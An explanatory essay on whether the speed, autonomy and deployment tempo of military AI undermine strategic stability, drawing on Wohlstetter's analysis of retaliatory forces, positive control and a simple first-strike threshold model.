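# Whether the speed, autonomy or deployment tempo of military AI can be destabilising in itself

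## What strategic stability is and why military AI raises the question

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival nuclear powers have little reason to start a nuclear war or an arms race, and are unlikely to enter a war by accident. American strategists developed the idea in the 1950s and early 1960s, and governments and scholars have since used it to judge weapons, treaties and war plans. Analysts now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Many call military AI destabilising, usually because the systems work very fast, act without waiting for a person's approval, or are being brought into service too quickly. Others reply that an AI system has no effect on stability until someone connects it to specific weapons, under specific orders and facing a specific rival.

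### Deterrence and the fear of a first strike

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it could gain. Between nuclear powers, that loss would come from retaliation, so deterrence depends on weapons that would still work after an attack. A first strike is the opening nuclear attack, and a second strike is retaliation by the side that was attacked. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its weapons, and some means of sending them orders, would survive a first strike. Missile submarines are especially important because they are hard for an enemy to find.

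A first strike on cities leaves the victim's missiles intact and able to retaliate. A counterforce strike aims at the other side's weapons, to reduce the retaliation to something the attacker might survive. Suppose two states each keep their missiles at a few known, unprotected sites, so that whichever fires first might destroy most of the other's force. In a crisis, each government then has a motive to fire even if it would much prefer peace, because it suspects that the other is about to fire for the same reason. The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin's critical history of the concept, Schelling took much from Albert Wohlstetter's paper on the "delicate balance of terror". The remedy that emerged was mutual vulnerability. If each side can do terrible damage after absorbing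 an attack, neither has a rational reason to attack first.

Early warning comes from satellites and radars that detect missile launches and track the missiles. In the United States, these sensors already do part of this work automatically, but human operators still interpret the data and assess the threat (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the wider system of people, procedures and links that carries a warning to a national leader and an order back to the forces.

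A government that doubts its weapons would survive an attack can compensate by changing its procedures for using them. Under launch on warning, it fires when sensors report an attack, before anything has landed. Under pre-delegation, it authorises subordinates or machines in advance to use weapons under stated conditions, so that retaliation does not depend on the capital surviving. Both procedures make a disarming attack less likely to succeed, but they also leave fewer chances to catch a mistake, which can have a mundane cause. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 set of essays, retells a case from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. A bear intruding at a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off alerts across the region, and at Volk airfield in Wisconsin the alarm announcing the start of a war sounded by mistake. An officer recognised the error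 before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

### Three meanings of stability

Strategists have never agreed on one definition of strategic stability. In the narrow sense, it means first-strike stability, in which neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. Many writers also call this crisis stability, but *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) treats first-strike stability as the part of crisis stability that concerns technical capabilities. Crisis stability would then also cover panic, bad advice and misread signals. The paper links the narrow definition of strategic stability to the US–Soviet joint statement of June 1990, the first time the two governments agreed on a use of the phrase.

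The middle sense adds arms-race stability, which holds when neither side is driven to expand or change its forces in response to the other. Arms races unfold over years, while a crisis may last days or minutes, but the underlying worry in both is often vulnerability. Writers on new technology usually also include the danger of war through accident or misperception. In the broad sense, strategic stability means the absence of any war among great powers, nuclear or conventional.

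A single measure can improve one kind of stability and weaken another. If a state that fears for its fixed missile silos builds missiles on trucks, which can move and hide, its rival can no longer hope to disarm it, so first-strike stability improves. But the rival's planners see a growing arsenal and may order more missiles of their own, which would weaken arms-race stability. Stability in the broad sense could improve or worsen, because two governments that feel sure of avoiding nuclear war may be more willing to risk a smaller one, a possibility known as the stability–instability paradox. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* offers this paradox as one reading of the war in Ukraine, where Russia invaded and Western states sent advanced weapons while both sides refrained from using nuclear weapons.

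States also want things other than stability. Gavin cites a memo that Schelling wrote for President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Schelling advised that, if the United States used nuclear weapons at all, it should choose targets mainly to raise the Soviet leaders' sense of risk, with military results secondary. Gavin says that little in this advice was stabilising, though it came from the man most closely associated with stability. American promises to defend distant allies also worked against stability, because a threat to start a nuclear war on an ally's behalf is hard to reconcile with a settled state of mutual vulnerability. So showing that a weapon is destabilising does not by itself show that its owner should give it up, because it may serve some other purpose the owner values.

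### Learned systems and their military uses

Most of the AI now in dispute consists of learned systems, software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from handwritten rules. In missile warning, for example, a programmer could write a rule that flags any object above a certain speed and altitude. To build a learned system for the same job, engineers might collect many past sensor tracks, label each one as a missile or something else, and let a training procedure adjust the software's internal numbers until its answers matched the labels. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force, using features such as an object's speed, shape and altitude.

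Training can use either labelled examples or a score to define a good answer. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes an early system that learned Atari video games by trial and error, with no examples of human play, and beat human experts at some of them. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, also learn from data, but a single model can converse, write software and reason about strategy. That breadth helps explain how the same commercial product can be used in both a budget office and a targeting cell.

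The Pentagon's best-known system, Maven Smart System, shows how far military uses of AI have spread. It began in 2017 as a project to sort drone footage and pick out possible militant hideouts, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It now combines data from many sources and can generate lists of targets. The Georgetown research centre CSET classes it as a decision-support system, meaning software that uses AI tools to take in, produce, share and act on information. In one army demonstration, 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations by region or function, use it for intelligence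 and operations. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) also lists logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgeting among its uses.

Chinese interests look similar, though the evidence is different. Georgetown researchers reviewed thousands of requests that the People's Liberation Army issued to suppliers over three years. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that they found requests for work on unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking and target acquisition. These requests are good evidence of what the army wants, but weaker evidence of its current capabilities.

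The United States is reorganising around weapons that act with less human direction. Project Agincourt, a Pentagon initiative to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems, should lead to a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December that the planning already had near-term deadlines.

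In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that nuclear applications of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They also note that China and the United States agreed in November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that integration is under way without the safety frameworks to manage it. These positions can be reconciled, since integration can be a low priority and still be happening, and Scharre and Depp themselves mention AI in the cybersecurity of NC3. According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit is also exploring how AI could combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats. AI that helps an operator interpret a warning is far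 from deciding on a launch, but it supplies some of the information used to make that decision.

AI can affect nuclear stability even if it is kept out of nuclear command. Missile submarines provide a second-strike capability only while they stay hidden. Pruet and colleagues ask readers to imagine that by 2030 AI has made undersea sensing technology advance ten times faster. By 2040, navies would face sensors that today's planners would not have expected for a century, while the newest American missile submarines were still entering service. This is a thought experiment, not a forecast, but it shows how AI used only for research could weaken a deterrent.

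Military AI can also contribute to a crisis through ordinary staff work. In the spring of 2026, during the Iran war, an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the resulting report linked the ship to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and found the error. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays this account from CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not comment. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that it remains unclear what checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the people planning the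 operation. If the account is right, a chatbot with no control over any weapon helped bring two nuclear powers close to an armed confrontation.

### Speed, autonomy and deployment tempo

Arguments about military AI often conflate speed, autonomy and deployment tempo. Speed is how quickly a system detects, assesses, decides or acts once an event begins. Autonomy is how much it does without a person approving the step. Deployment tempo is how quickly new capabilities enter a force, and how quickly they change once there. Autonomy causes the most confusion because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Asking about particular steps helps, because a system may search for targets by itself and still need a person's approval to fire.

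The Phalanx gun, which defends American warships against missiles that have got past their outer defences, is both fast and autonomous. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) describes a weapon that can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and check for a kill by itself, firing 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft. But the Navy installed the first version in 1980, the next in 1988 and another in 1999, so crews, commanders and rival navies had years to learn what each version did.

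Maven's targeting work is fast but less autonomous. It could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and about 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media (2026), which drew on the reporter Katrina Manson. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision, but Manson doubts that they can still check the work properly at that pace. High speed may therefore weaken the control that humans formally have, which is a reason to measure speed and autonomy separately.

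Office software is the clearest case of deployment tempo. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, ordered its AI office to make the latest commercial models available to users within 30 days of public release. The same memorandum listed GenAI.mil, a programme to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models, as one of seven priority projects. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million of them had used it within five months. A clerk who asks a chatbot to summarise a supply report may be using a different model from the one used a few weeks earlier, even though the tool is neither a fast weapon nor an autonomous one.

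Analysts have called the speed, autonomy and deployment tempo of military AI destabilising, but they can mean quite different things by the word. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that people make worse decisions under severe time pressure because they fall back on mental shortcuts, and it concludes that compressed timelines are "in themselves detractors from strategic stability". It also says that space surveillance gives leaders more time in a crisis and that AI analysis helps them pick out real signals. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, argues that AI's potential to upset the military balance depends on how social, organisational, cultural, doctrinal and technical factors work together. A claim that one of these properties is destabilising may therefore be about the machine itself or about the forces,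 orders and rivals around it.

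## Wohlstetter's account of stability as a property of opposed systems

The idea that a weapon's effect on stability depends on the forces, orders and rivals around it owes much to Albert Wohlstetter. He was a mathematical logician who joined the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, and spent much of the 1950s studying whether American bombers could survive a Soviet attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued against the belief that two states with nuclear weapons automatically deter each other. A shorter version appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959 and was an instant sensation, according to The Defense Post (2024). A second essay, "Theory and Opposed-Systems Design" (1968), explained the method behind the argument. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) reprints both essays, along with Wohlstetter's long letter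 to the historian Michael Howard on the history of nuclear strategy.

### Striking second

In 1958 most Western writers on defence thought general nuclear war very unlikely, because each side could destroy the other's cities. Wohlstetter objected that owning bombs is different from being able to deliver them after an attack. The journalist Richard Rovere had imagined a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads, and a missile for each, facing an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, and wrote that even then only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would arrive. He put the chance of a given bomber surviving at about one in a million, even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of a hit that put them inside the crater.

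He thought counting weapons was equally misleading. One outdated bomb from an obsolete aircraft might destroy many modern jets on the ground, so a government could match its rival weapon for weapon and still have almost nothing left to retaliate with after an attack. Around 1960 he made the same complaint about the "missile gap", the Soviet lead in missiles that Senator John F. Kennedy warned of in speeches, because people who used the phrase were comparing the two forces only as they stood before an attack.

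Wohlstetter had in mind the bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's nuclear bombers. He and three RAND colleagues, Fred Hoffman, Robert Lutz and Henry Rowen, studied them in the early 1950s. As he told Howard, American planners expected a Soviet raid on cities and industry with anywhere from 500 to more than 1,000 bombers, so they put most of their radars in the industrial Northeast and near coastal cities. Most SAC bases were outside radar cover, in the South and West, where the flying weather was good. Crews normally kept the bombers stripped down for maintenance, so very few could have flown within six hours of a warning. A huge raid on the cities would probably have given SAC enough notice, but a small raid aimed straight at the bases might have given almost none. The RAND team found that as few as 30 bombs of 40 kilotons each would have had deadly results, at a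 time when American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 400.

The radar network suited the attack its planners expected, and the maintenance routine kept a high share of bombers available to a commander who had a day or two's notice. Together they created a danger that became visible only when someone asked how an enemy would try to destroy the bombers. Wohlstetter said that plans that skipped this question relied on "Western-preferred Soviet strategies", meaning the attacks the defender would find most convenient.

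In the 1968 essay, Wohlstetter called his alternative opposed-systems design. Analysts using it study forces, procedures, costs and politics together, against an adversary who adapts. Military planners have to allow for a government that watches their choices and changes its own in reply, whereas engineers planning a telephone network have to allow for storms and earthquakes, with sabotage only a minor worry. Analysts also treat a government's aims as provisional, because the analysis may show that two aims conflict or that one costs more than it is worth.

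### The six hurdles

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that any retaliatory force must clear:

1. It must run steadily in peacetime, at a cost the state can bear and without too many accidents and false alarms.
2. It must survive the enemy's attack.
3. Someone must decide to retaliate and get the order through.
4. The weapons must reach enemy territory with enough fuel to finish the mission.
5. They must get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.
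6. They must destroy their targets in spite of shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

A force must clear all six hurdles to be of use. None of the weapons then in service or in prospect did well at all six, and a design that helped at one hurdle often hurt at another. The Polaris missile submarine was likely to survive an attack because it could hide, but an enemy could make the order to fire hard to deliver by jamming long-distance radio or destroying the communication centres. Polaris missiles were also small, so they carried fewer decoys and less explosive power than larger ones. The lower explosive power mattered if the other side built shelters. By Wohlstetter's estimate, five half-megaton weapons with an average accuracy of two miles might kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000. Strong blast shelters would raise the number of weapons needed to about 60, and deep rock shelters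 might raise it above a thousand.

Dispersal had a similar drawback. Spreading bombers over more bases forces an attacker to use more weapons, but the defender must pay for every base. A squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and equipment, might cost half a billion dollars over five years. If it had no other protection, one Soviet missile costing perhaps 16 million dollars might destroy it. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter thought the attacker's cost advantage was about ten to one.

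An invented example shows how the hurdles combine. Suppose a state can afford 1,000 weapons, which is where the first hurdle comes in. An attack leaves 30% of them intact. Of those, 80% get the order, 90% of the remainder reach enemy territory, 70% of those penetrate the defences, and 80% of those destroy their targets:

1,000 × 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80 ≈ 121

Now suppose a better communications network gets the order to 95% of the surviving weapons, so that about 23 more weapons succeed. If only 10% of the force survives the attack, the same network adds about 8, because fewer weapons are left to receive the order. The network therefore contributes about three times as much to deterrence in the first case as in the second.

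The enemy can do the same calculation. The next table, which also uses invented figures, starts from the 121 successful weapons and shows the effect of the enemy lowering any one of the five rates by 20 percentage points.

| Rate the enemy reduces | Change | Weapons that still succeed | Weapons lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive the attack | 30% to 10% | 40 | 81 |
| Get the order | 80% to 60% | 91 | 30 |
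| Reach enemy territory | 90% to 70% | 94 | 27 |
| Penetrate defences | 70% to 50% | 86 | 35 |
| Destroy the target | 80% to 60% | 91 | 30 |

The same reduction does the most damage where the rate is lowest. A real enemy would also compare the resources each attack requires, and might attack communications first if jamming required few. The defender would learn little from an average of the five rates, because the enemy chooses where to concentrate its effort. Wohlstetter added that the attacker can watch how the defender is doing at each hurdle and choose when to strike, so the defender has to be ready all the time.

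Simple multiplication probably overstates how many retaliating weapons would succeed, because the rates affect one another. If only 10% of the 1,000 weapons survive, 72 of them reach the enemy's defences instead of 216, and the defences can concentrate on fewer targets. If that cut the penetration rate from 70% to 40%, about 23 weapons would succeed, well below the 40 in the table. Wohlstetter saw this effect in force budgets. A state that spends so much on protecting each weapon that it can buy only a few may lose a disproportionate share of them to the enemy's defences.

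### Thor and Jupiter

In 1958 Washington was arranging to station Thor and Jupiter, America's first intermediate-range ballistic missiles, with its European allies. They seemed a natural answer to Soviet rockets. Bases in Europe would make up for the American missiles' shorter range, and allied governments would share control of the weapons. Many people also expected a missile to offer a "push-button" response, much quicker than a bomber's.

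Wohlstetter broke that response into stages and found that only the flight was fast. A commander could launch bombers on an uncertain warning and recall them if it proved false, but no one had a dependable way to recall a missile. Leaders would therefore need much clearer evidence before firing one, so they would take longer to decide and might never do so. Shared control would slow them further, since two governments could read the same warning differently or see different interests at stake. Preparation was also slow. The early missiles used liquid oxygen, which crews could not keep in them for long, and countdowns were prone to interruption. In this respect, Thor and Jupiter would be less ready than bombers on alert.

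Their bases were also too close to the Soviet Union for a weapon meant to retaliate. Wohlstetter estimated that the Soviet Union could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive yield against nearby bases as it could at intercontinental range, with more than twice the missile accuracy. The bases would have little warning, and according to press reports, the planned sites did not even include bomb-resistant shelters. The Air Force had already brought many of its bombers home from overseas bases because they were so vulnerable there, and Wohlstetter asked why missiles should be any safer.

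Missiles too exposed to survive an attack could still be used to launch one. From close range they could hit a poorly protected Soviet force before it got off the ground, and Soviet leaders would have trouble telling whether their owners meant to do so. Wohlstetter concluded that such a force, if it lacked the ability to strike back, "would tend to provoke rather than to deter general war". The short flight time of exposed missiles therefore gave the Soviet Union a reason to attack first, although it could have added to a credible threat of retaliation if the missiles had been well protected.

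He did see some value in the deployment. It reassured allies who feared that America would no longer defend them, and if a war began by accident, nearby missiles might disrupt the enemy's second wave. He also expected solid fuels, better accuracy and mobile launchers to fix some of the missiles' defects within a few years. He was judging particular missiles at particular sites in the early 1960s, and he complained that terms like "modern weapons" hid such details.

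In 1968 he extended the complaint to performance figures in general. An aircraft's top speed or range, often used as a measure of military strength, leaves out cost and is a poor guide to how a whole force would perform. A nuclear-powered bomber would have had enormous range, but it would have been so expensive that buying it on a fixed budget would have reduced the strength America could project even nearby. In his example from conventional war, the United States could move four times as much to the border between Thailand and Laos from 8,500 miles away as China could from 450 miles. Ports, roads and railways inside the region limited both sides far more than distance did.

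### The gun duel

If the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other's retaliatory force and society by striking first, Wohlstetter argued, their position would resemble a gun duel in an old Western. Whoever shoots first may escape unhurt, and neither man has a reasonable hope of surviving any other way. Waiting is therefore dangerous for both, which is the logic behind Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

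The image had a precursor in a September 1944 report on the future of nuclear energy by scientists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The scientists compared nuclear-armed states to two men with machine guns in a room 100 feet square. They also described a war in which one country destroyed the other's cities and then lost its own the next day. Wohlstetter pointed out to Howard that these two pictures are incompatible, because the first man to fire wins, whereas a country that destroys only cities leaves the other side's weapons intact and so gains nothing by going first. The economist Jacob Viner had made the point about cities in November 1945, when he asked what difference it would make which country lost its cities at nine in the morning and which at noon.

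Viner assumed that atomic bombs would remain too scarce and expensive to use on anything but cities. Once governments had enough to attack bomber bases as well, his conclusion no longer necessarily followed. But the scientists' room was not inevitable either, because a state could shelter its weapons, hide them or keep them moving. The bomb was the same in both accounts, so which one was closer to the truth depended on how many bombs each side had, where it kept its forces and how well it protected them.

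### Readiness, accidents and positive control

A state may protect its forces and discourage a planned attack by keeping them on higher alert, spreading them out or moving them around. Wohlstetter admitted that these measures also raise the risk of a war nobody intended, by a smaller but still significant amount. He called this "a very unpleasant interaction". Such a war could start if a machine failed, an individual acted on his own, or a government misread an ambiguous signal. B-47 bombers had already had accidents that year at Sidi Slimane in Morocco and at Florence, South Carolina.

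Wohlstetter came close to blaming speed itself in this passage when he wrote that the spread of nuclear weapons, their greater readiness and the shrinking time for decisions "must inevitably raise the risk of accident". But he soon added that strategies of deterrence do not all carry the same risk, and that planners should look for ways to reduce accidents without making a surprise attack correspondingly easier. So he thought that shorter decision times make accidents more likely, other things being equal, but that people could change those other things.

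His main example was positive control, the procedure first known as "fail-safe". When a serious but uncertain warning came in, SAC's bombers would take off and fly towards their targets, but they would turn back unless they received a specific order to go on. The alternative was to tell crews to continue unless someone recalled them, so a crew whose radio failed during a false alarm could miss the recall and start a war alone. Under positive control, that crew would go home. In a real attack, the same radio failure would remove only a small part of the retaliatory force.

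A hypothetical example illustrates why Wohlstetter thought the alternative to positive control so dangerous. Suppose 300 bombers take off on a false alarm under orders to continue unless recalled, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing the recall. The chance that at least one flies on is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. After ten such alarms it is about 95%. The calculation assumes that each radio fails independently, so a fault that affected many aircraft at once would change the figures. Positive control also handles that case better, because crews that hear nothing turn back.

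The procedure allowed a fast launch without a fast decision to attack, because bombers could leave their vulnerable bases within minutes while leaders took some extra time to find out whether the warning was real. But it worked only with weapons that could be recalled, which the Thor and Jupiter missiles could not be. Governments could also still misjudge the situation, and a rival might find the take-offs alarming. The Soviet government had protested at the United Nations about supposed flights of this kind over the Arctic. The US government replied that the flights had taken place only in planned exercises, and suggested that a government worried about surprise attack should accept President Eisenhower's "open skies" plan for aerial inspection. Wohlstetter thought this absurd, because aerial photographs could not show where a training flight would end up or what the men at a missile base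 intended.

Wohlstetter came to prefer defences that needed little warning. According to the 1968 essay, the bomber system his team designed for the 1950s relied on alert crews reacting to radar. The team already expected ballistic missiles to cut the warning time so sharply in the early 1960s that fast reactions would no longer be enough. Shelters and constant movement would then be essential, both to help the force survive a real attack and to make a hasty, irreversible response to a false alarm less likely. Leaders who know that enough weapons will survive an attack can wait to find out whether one is really happening.

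Launch on warning gives up this advantage. Henry Rowen notes in Zarate and Sokolski's collection that some senior officers still believed in the policy long after they had accepted the need for protected forces, a belief he thought dangerous. Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's systems analysis office in the 1960s, writes that Wohlstetter always opposed keeping missiles ready to launch on warning.

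### Politics as part of the system

Whether a retaliatory force deters an adversary depends partly on what the adversary expects to happen if it does not attack. Wohlstetter called deterrence "a matter of comparative risks". Soviet leaders might see striking first as the smaller risk if they faced a disastrous defeat in a limited war, a revolt in Eastern Europe that could spread to Russia, or an American attack that they believed was coming. A force that deterred them in a quiet year might therefore fail in a crisis, even if neither side's weapons had changed.

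Limited war worried Wohlstetter for this reason. A limited nuclear war would move very fast and unpredictably, and would force leaders to hand authority to local commanders. Sudden reversals could make waiting look more dangerous than an all-out attack. He thought such a war would put the greatest possible strain on deterrence, and he wanted more spending on conventional forces to reduce the need to fight one. Speed and delegated authority both reduce stability here, but in the middle of a war between nuclear powers, when each side already fears the other's next move.

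Allies affected the force in more practical ways. In the early 1950s the United States had rights to use bases in more than two dozen countries. Wohlstetter's team assumed that the United States would lose some of those rights during the decade but keep most of them, and tested different basing plans against possible losses. He wrote that losing a base could change the number of aircraft and tankers required as much as a change in fuel consumption could. A plan that looked technically sound could also fail because allied voters or ministers would not accept it. Missiles on trucks might be harder to destroy, but convoys of them on European roads would raise grave political questions, and more armed bombers in the air would add to allies' existing fears of an accident.

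### Whether the balance was delicate

Wohlstetter's most formidable critic was P. M. S. Blackett, a British physicist and Nobel laureate who had pioneered operational research, the scientific study of military operations, during the Second World War. Wohlstetter had already singled out an error of his in 1958. Blackett's 1956 book had judged it unlikely that the Americans could make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. They could, but this was secret, and not knowing it undermined his calculations.

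Blackett replied in the magazine *Encounter* in April 1961. He argued that a surprise attack would be neither sane nor attractive unless it was nearly 100% effective, and that Wohlstetter and others had produced no convincing evidence that the Soviet Union could achieve this. The Spectator's *Trigger Fingers* (1961) agreed with him, stating that the deterrents on both sides "really deter".

In his letter to Howard, Wohlstetter used Blackett's own wartime work against him. Blackett had once listed 21 variables that affected the hunt for German submarines by aircraft, from crew morale to cloud height, and had called it absurd to solve the problem without operational data. A nuclear attack on SAC involved many more variables, yet people who had never seen the data were confidently predicting its result. Some of them relied on rumours, such as the popular belief that a third of SAC's bombers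 were in the air and ready for combat at all times. Congressional hearings in 1956 had shown that the average bomber flew for 31 hours a month, or about 4% of the time, including training flights without bombs.

The RAND team had also chosen assumptions that favoured America. It gave the Soviet attackers mostly old piston-engined bombers and small atomic bombs, when intelligence analysts already expected them to have much more powerful bombs. If SAC did badly against this force, it would do worse against a stronger one. The team spent fifteen months checking its results and gave more than 90 briefings to military audiences, including many specialists who did not want to believe the conclusions. This is good evidence that the bomber force of the mid-1950s was vulnerable.

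It is weaker evidence about 1961, when Blackett was writing. Better-protected weapons were on the way, and Enthoven recalls that President Kennedy sped up the Polaris submarines and the Minuteman missiles in underground silos. Wohlstetter told Howard that the 1958 essay "was not about the vulnerability of strategic forces in 1958". That is hard to reconcile with the essay's opening, where he calls the balance "in fact precarious", but it fits most of the argument, which is about the conditions a force would have to meet. The balance may well have been delicate in 1955 and much sturdier a few years later, partly because governments had taken the warning seriously.

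Other critics thought the calculations overlooked what deters leaders from attacking. In a 1984 essay, McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, defended what he called existential deterrence. He argued that large nuclear forces deter simply by existing, because no leader could be sure of escaping retaliation and even a little of it would be a catastrophe. Schelling had made a related argument about threats that leave something to chance. Rowen found Schelling's theory plausible, though not wholly comforting.

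Wohlstetter answered that uncertainty does not affect both sides equally. A defender who does not know how accurate the enemy's missiles are should worry, but the enemy may know. He also pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered. If its leaders expected to lose considerably fewer, and thought that waiting would be worse, they might risk an attack.

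His opponents have the better of the argument on this point, at least for ordinary times. The product of the six hurdles estimates how many weapons would succeed, but it doesn't show whether 121, 40 or 8 would be enough to deter. Wohlstetter could not have learned from operational data about bombers how many deaths Soviet leaders would accept. History also partly supports Bundy. Wohlstetter believed that the Soviet bomber force was even more concentrated and vulnerable than the American one, so that neither side had a second-strike capability in the mid-1950s, yet neither attacked. He had allowed for this in a RAND report that he co-wrote in 1956, which stated that a Soviet attack did not seem imminent and that the decision would depend on the alternatives. Still, the episode suggests that a force can stay vulnerable for years without a war, and that the danger lies mainly in a crisis that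 makes waiting look worse than attacking.

Some of his admirers drew a different lesson. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* agreed that America should judge its deterrent by what would survive an attack, and concluded that the deterrent must be "overwhelming — not marginal". More weapons would help if some of them survived, but Wohlstetter had warned against relying on numbers for safety, because the attacker could often destroy a new target for much less than it cost to build. Scholars still debate his question. *The Delicacy of the Nuclear Balance* (2020), a chapter in a book on nuclear competition in the 1970s, ranks his article among the most important in the history of security studies.

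### Where the method worked badly

Wohlstetter acknowledged that his approach worked best when a few measurable quantities dominated the result. An analyst who knew the accuracy and explosive power of 50 or 100 missiles could predict fairly well what they would do to ten or so unprotected air bases that had no warning. The approach worked worst for war between large armies, where the outcome depends on terrain, training and morale. In the 1968 essay he said he knew of no convincing analysis of such a war. He found it paradoxical that he could predict some wars that had never happened better than the kind people had fought for centuries.

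The usual mathematical tool for battles was a pair of equations that the engineer Frederick Lanchester had published during the First World War. If A and B are the sizes of two armies, each army shrinks at a rate proportional to the size of the other:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Here a and b stand for how much destruction one unit of each army can cause in a given time. The equations are easy to solve, and they fit some real battles. But they treat a and b as constants, when in a ground war they may change from one hillside to the next.

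Wohlstetter's example was Israel. Before the Suez campaign of 1956, new arms deals had drastically increased Egypt's superiority in tanks and jets, to about four to one. In 1967 Egypt had about 430 combat aircraft and Israel about 200. The Israelis thought that their skill and morale made up for much of the difference, but nobody had a unit for measuring morale or a formula for weighing it against tanks. Both governments had to rely on intuition, which Wohlstetter observed "did not serve the two sides equally".

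Wohlstetter also limited his studies to the next ten or fifteen years at most, because new weapons took about that long to go from a proven principle to wide use. Beyond a decade, the political possibilities became too numerous to test. Within that period an analyst could list the weapons each side was likely to have, estimate how they would perform and work out what an intelligent enemy might do about them.

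## What it means to call a capability destabilising

Wohlstetter's verdict on Thor and Jupiter applied to particular missiles at particular sites. People who call a whole class of weapons destabilising are usually making a broader claim, and they rarely specify its scope.

The strongest version is the intrinsic claim, that a capability lowers stability in every system it is added to. One realistic pair of opposed forces in which the capability does not lower stability is enough to refute it.

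The tendency claim is that a capability lowers stability in most of the systems likely to exist. A single counterexample does not refute it. A critic would have to examine the states that might plausibly acquire the capability, and the rivals they would face, and show that stability would rise or stay the same in most cases.

The system claim is that whether a capability raises or lowers stability depends on the rest of the system. Refuting it requires showing that the capability shifts stability in the same direction in every system.

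The tendency claim and the system claim can both be true. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide missile defences "generally" erode first-strike stability, but allowed that a limited deployment might not. By contrast, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* uses the wording of an intrinsic claim when it describes compressed timelines as harmful "in themselves".

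### A threshold for striking first

A simple model shows what a capability would have to change. Suppose that a state in a crisis can strike first and lose F to the retaliation, or it can wait. If it waits and its rival strikes, it loses S. If it waits and peace holds, it loses nothing. Let p be the chance, in its own estimate, that the rival will attack. Waiting then costs p × S on average, so the state does better to strike when

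p × S > F, or p > F/S

With F = 90 and S = 100, the threshold is 0.9, so a government would have to be at least 90% sure of an attack before striking made sense. If F falls to 30, the threshold falls to 0.3, and the same government might strike even if it thought an attack was less likely than not.

Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general who worked at RAND, came to this comparison because the usual one bothered him. In his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND), he recalls that American analysts normally compared what the Soviet Union would lose by striking first with what it would lose under the status quo, which was nothing. On that basis, almost any nuclear war looked unattractive. But in a crisis, Soviet leaders might think the real alternative to striking first was striking second, after an American attack.

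F and S depend on more than one side's weapons. F is the damage from what the rival can still launch after the attack, so it depends on the striker's accuracy and any defences around the striker's cities, and on how well the rival hides its forces and protects its communications. S depends on the rival's whole force and how much of it the rival would aim at cities. A new missile might cut F from 90 to 30 against a country that parks its bombers in rows, but leave F at 90 against one that keeps its submarines at sea.

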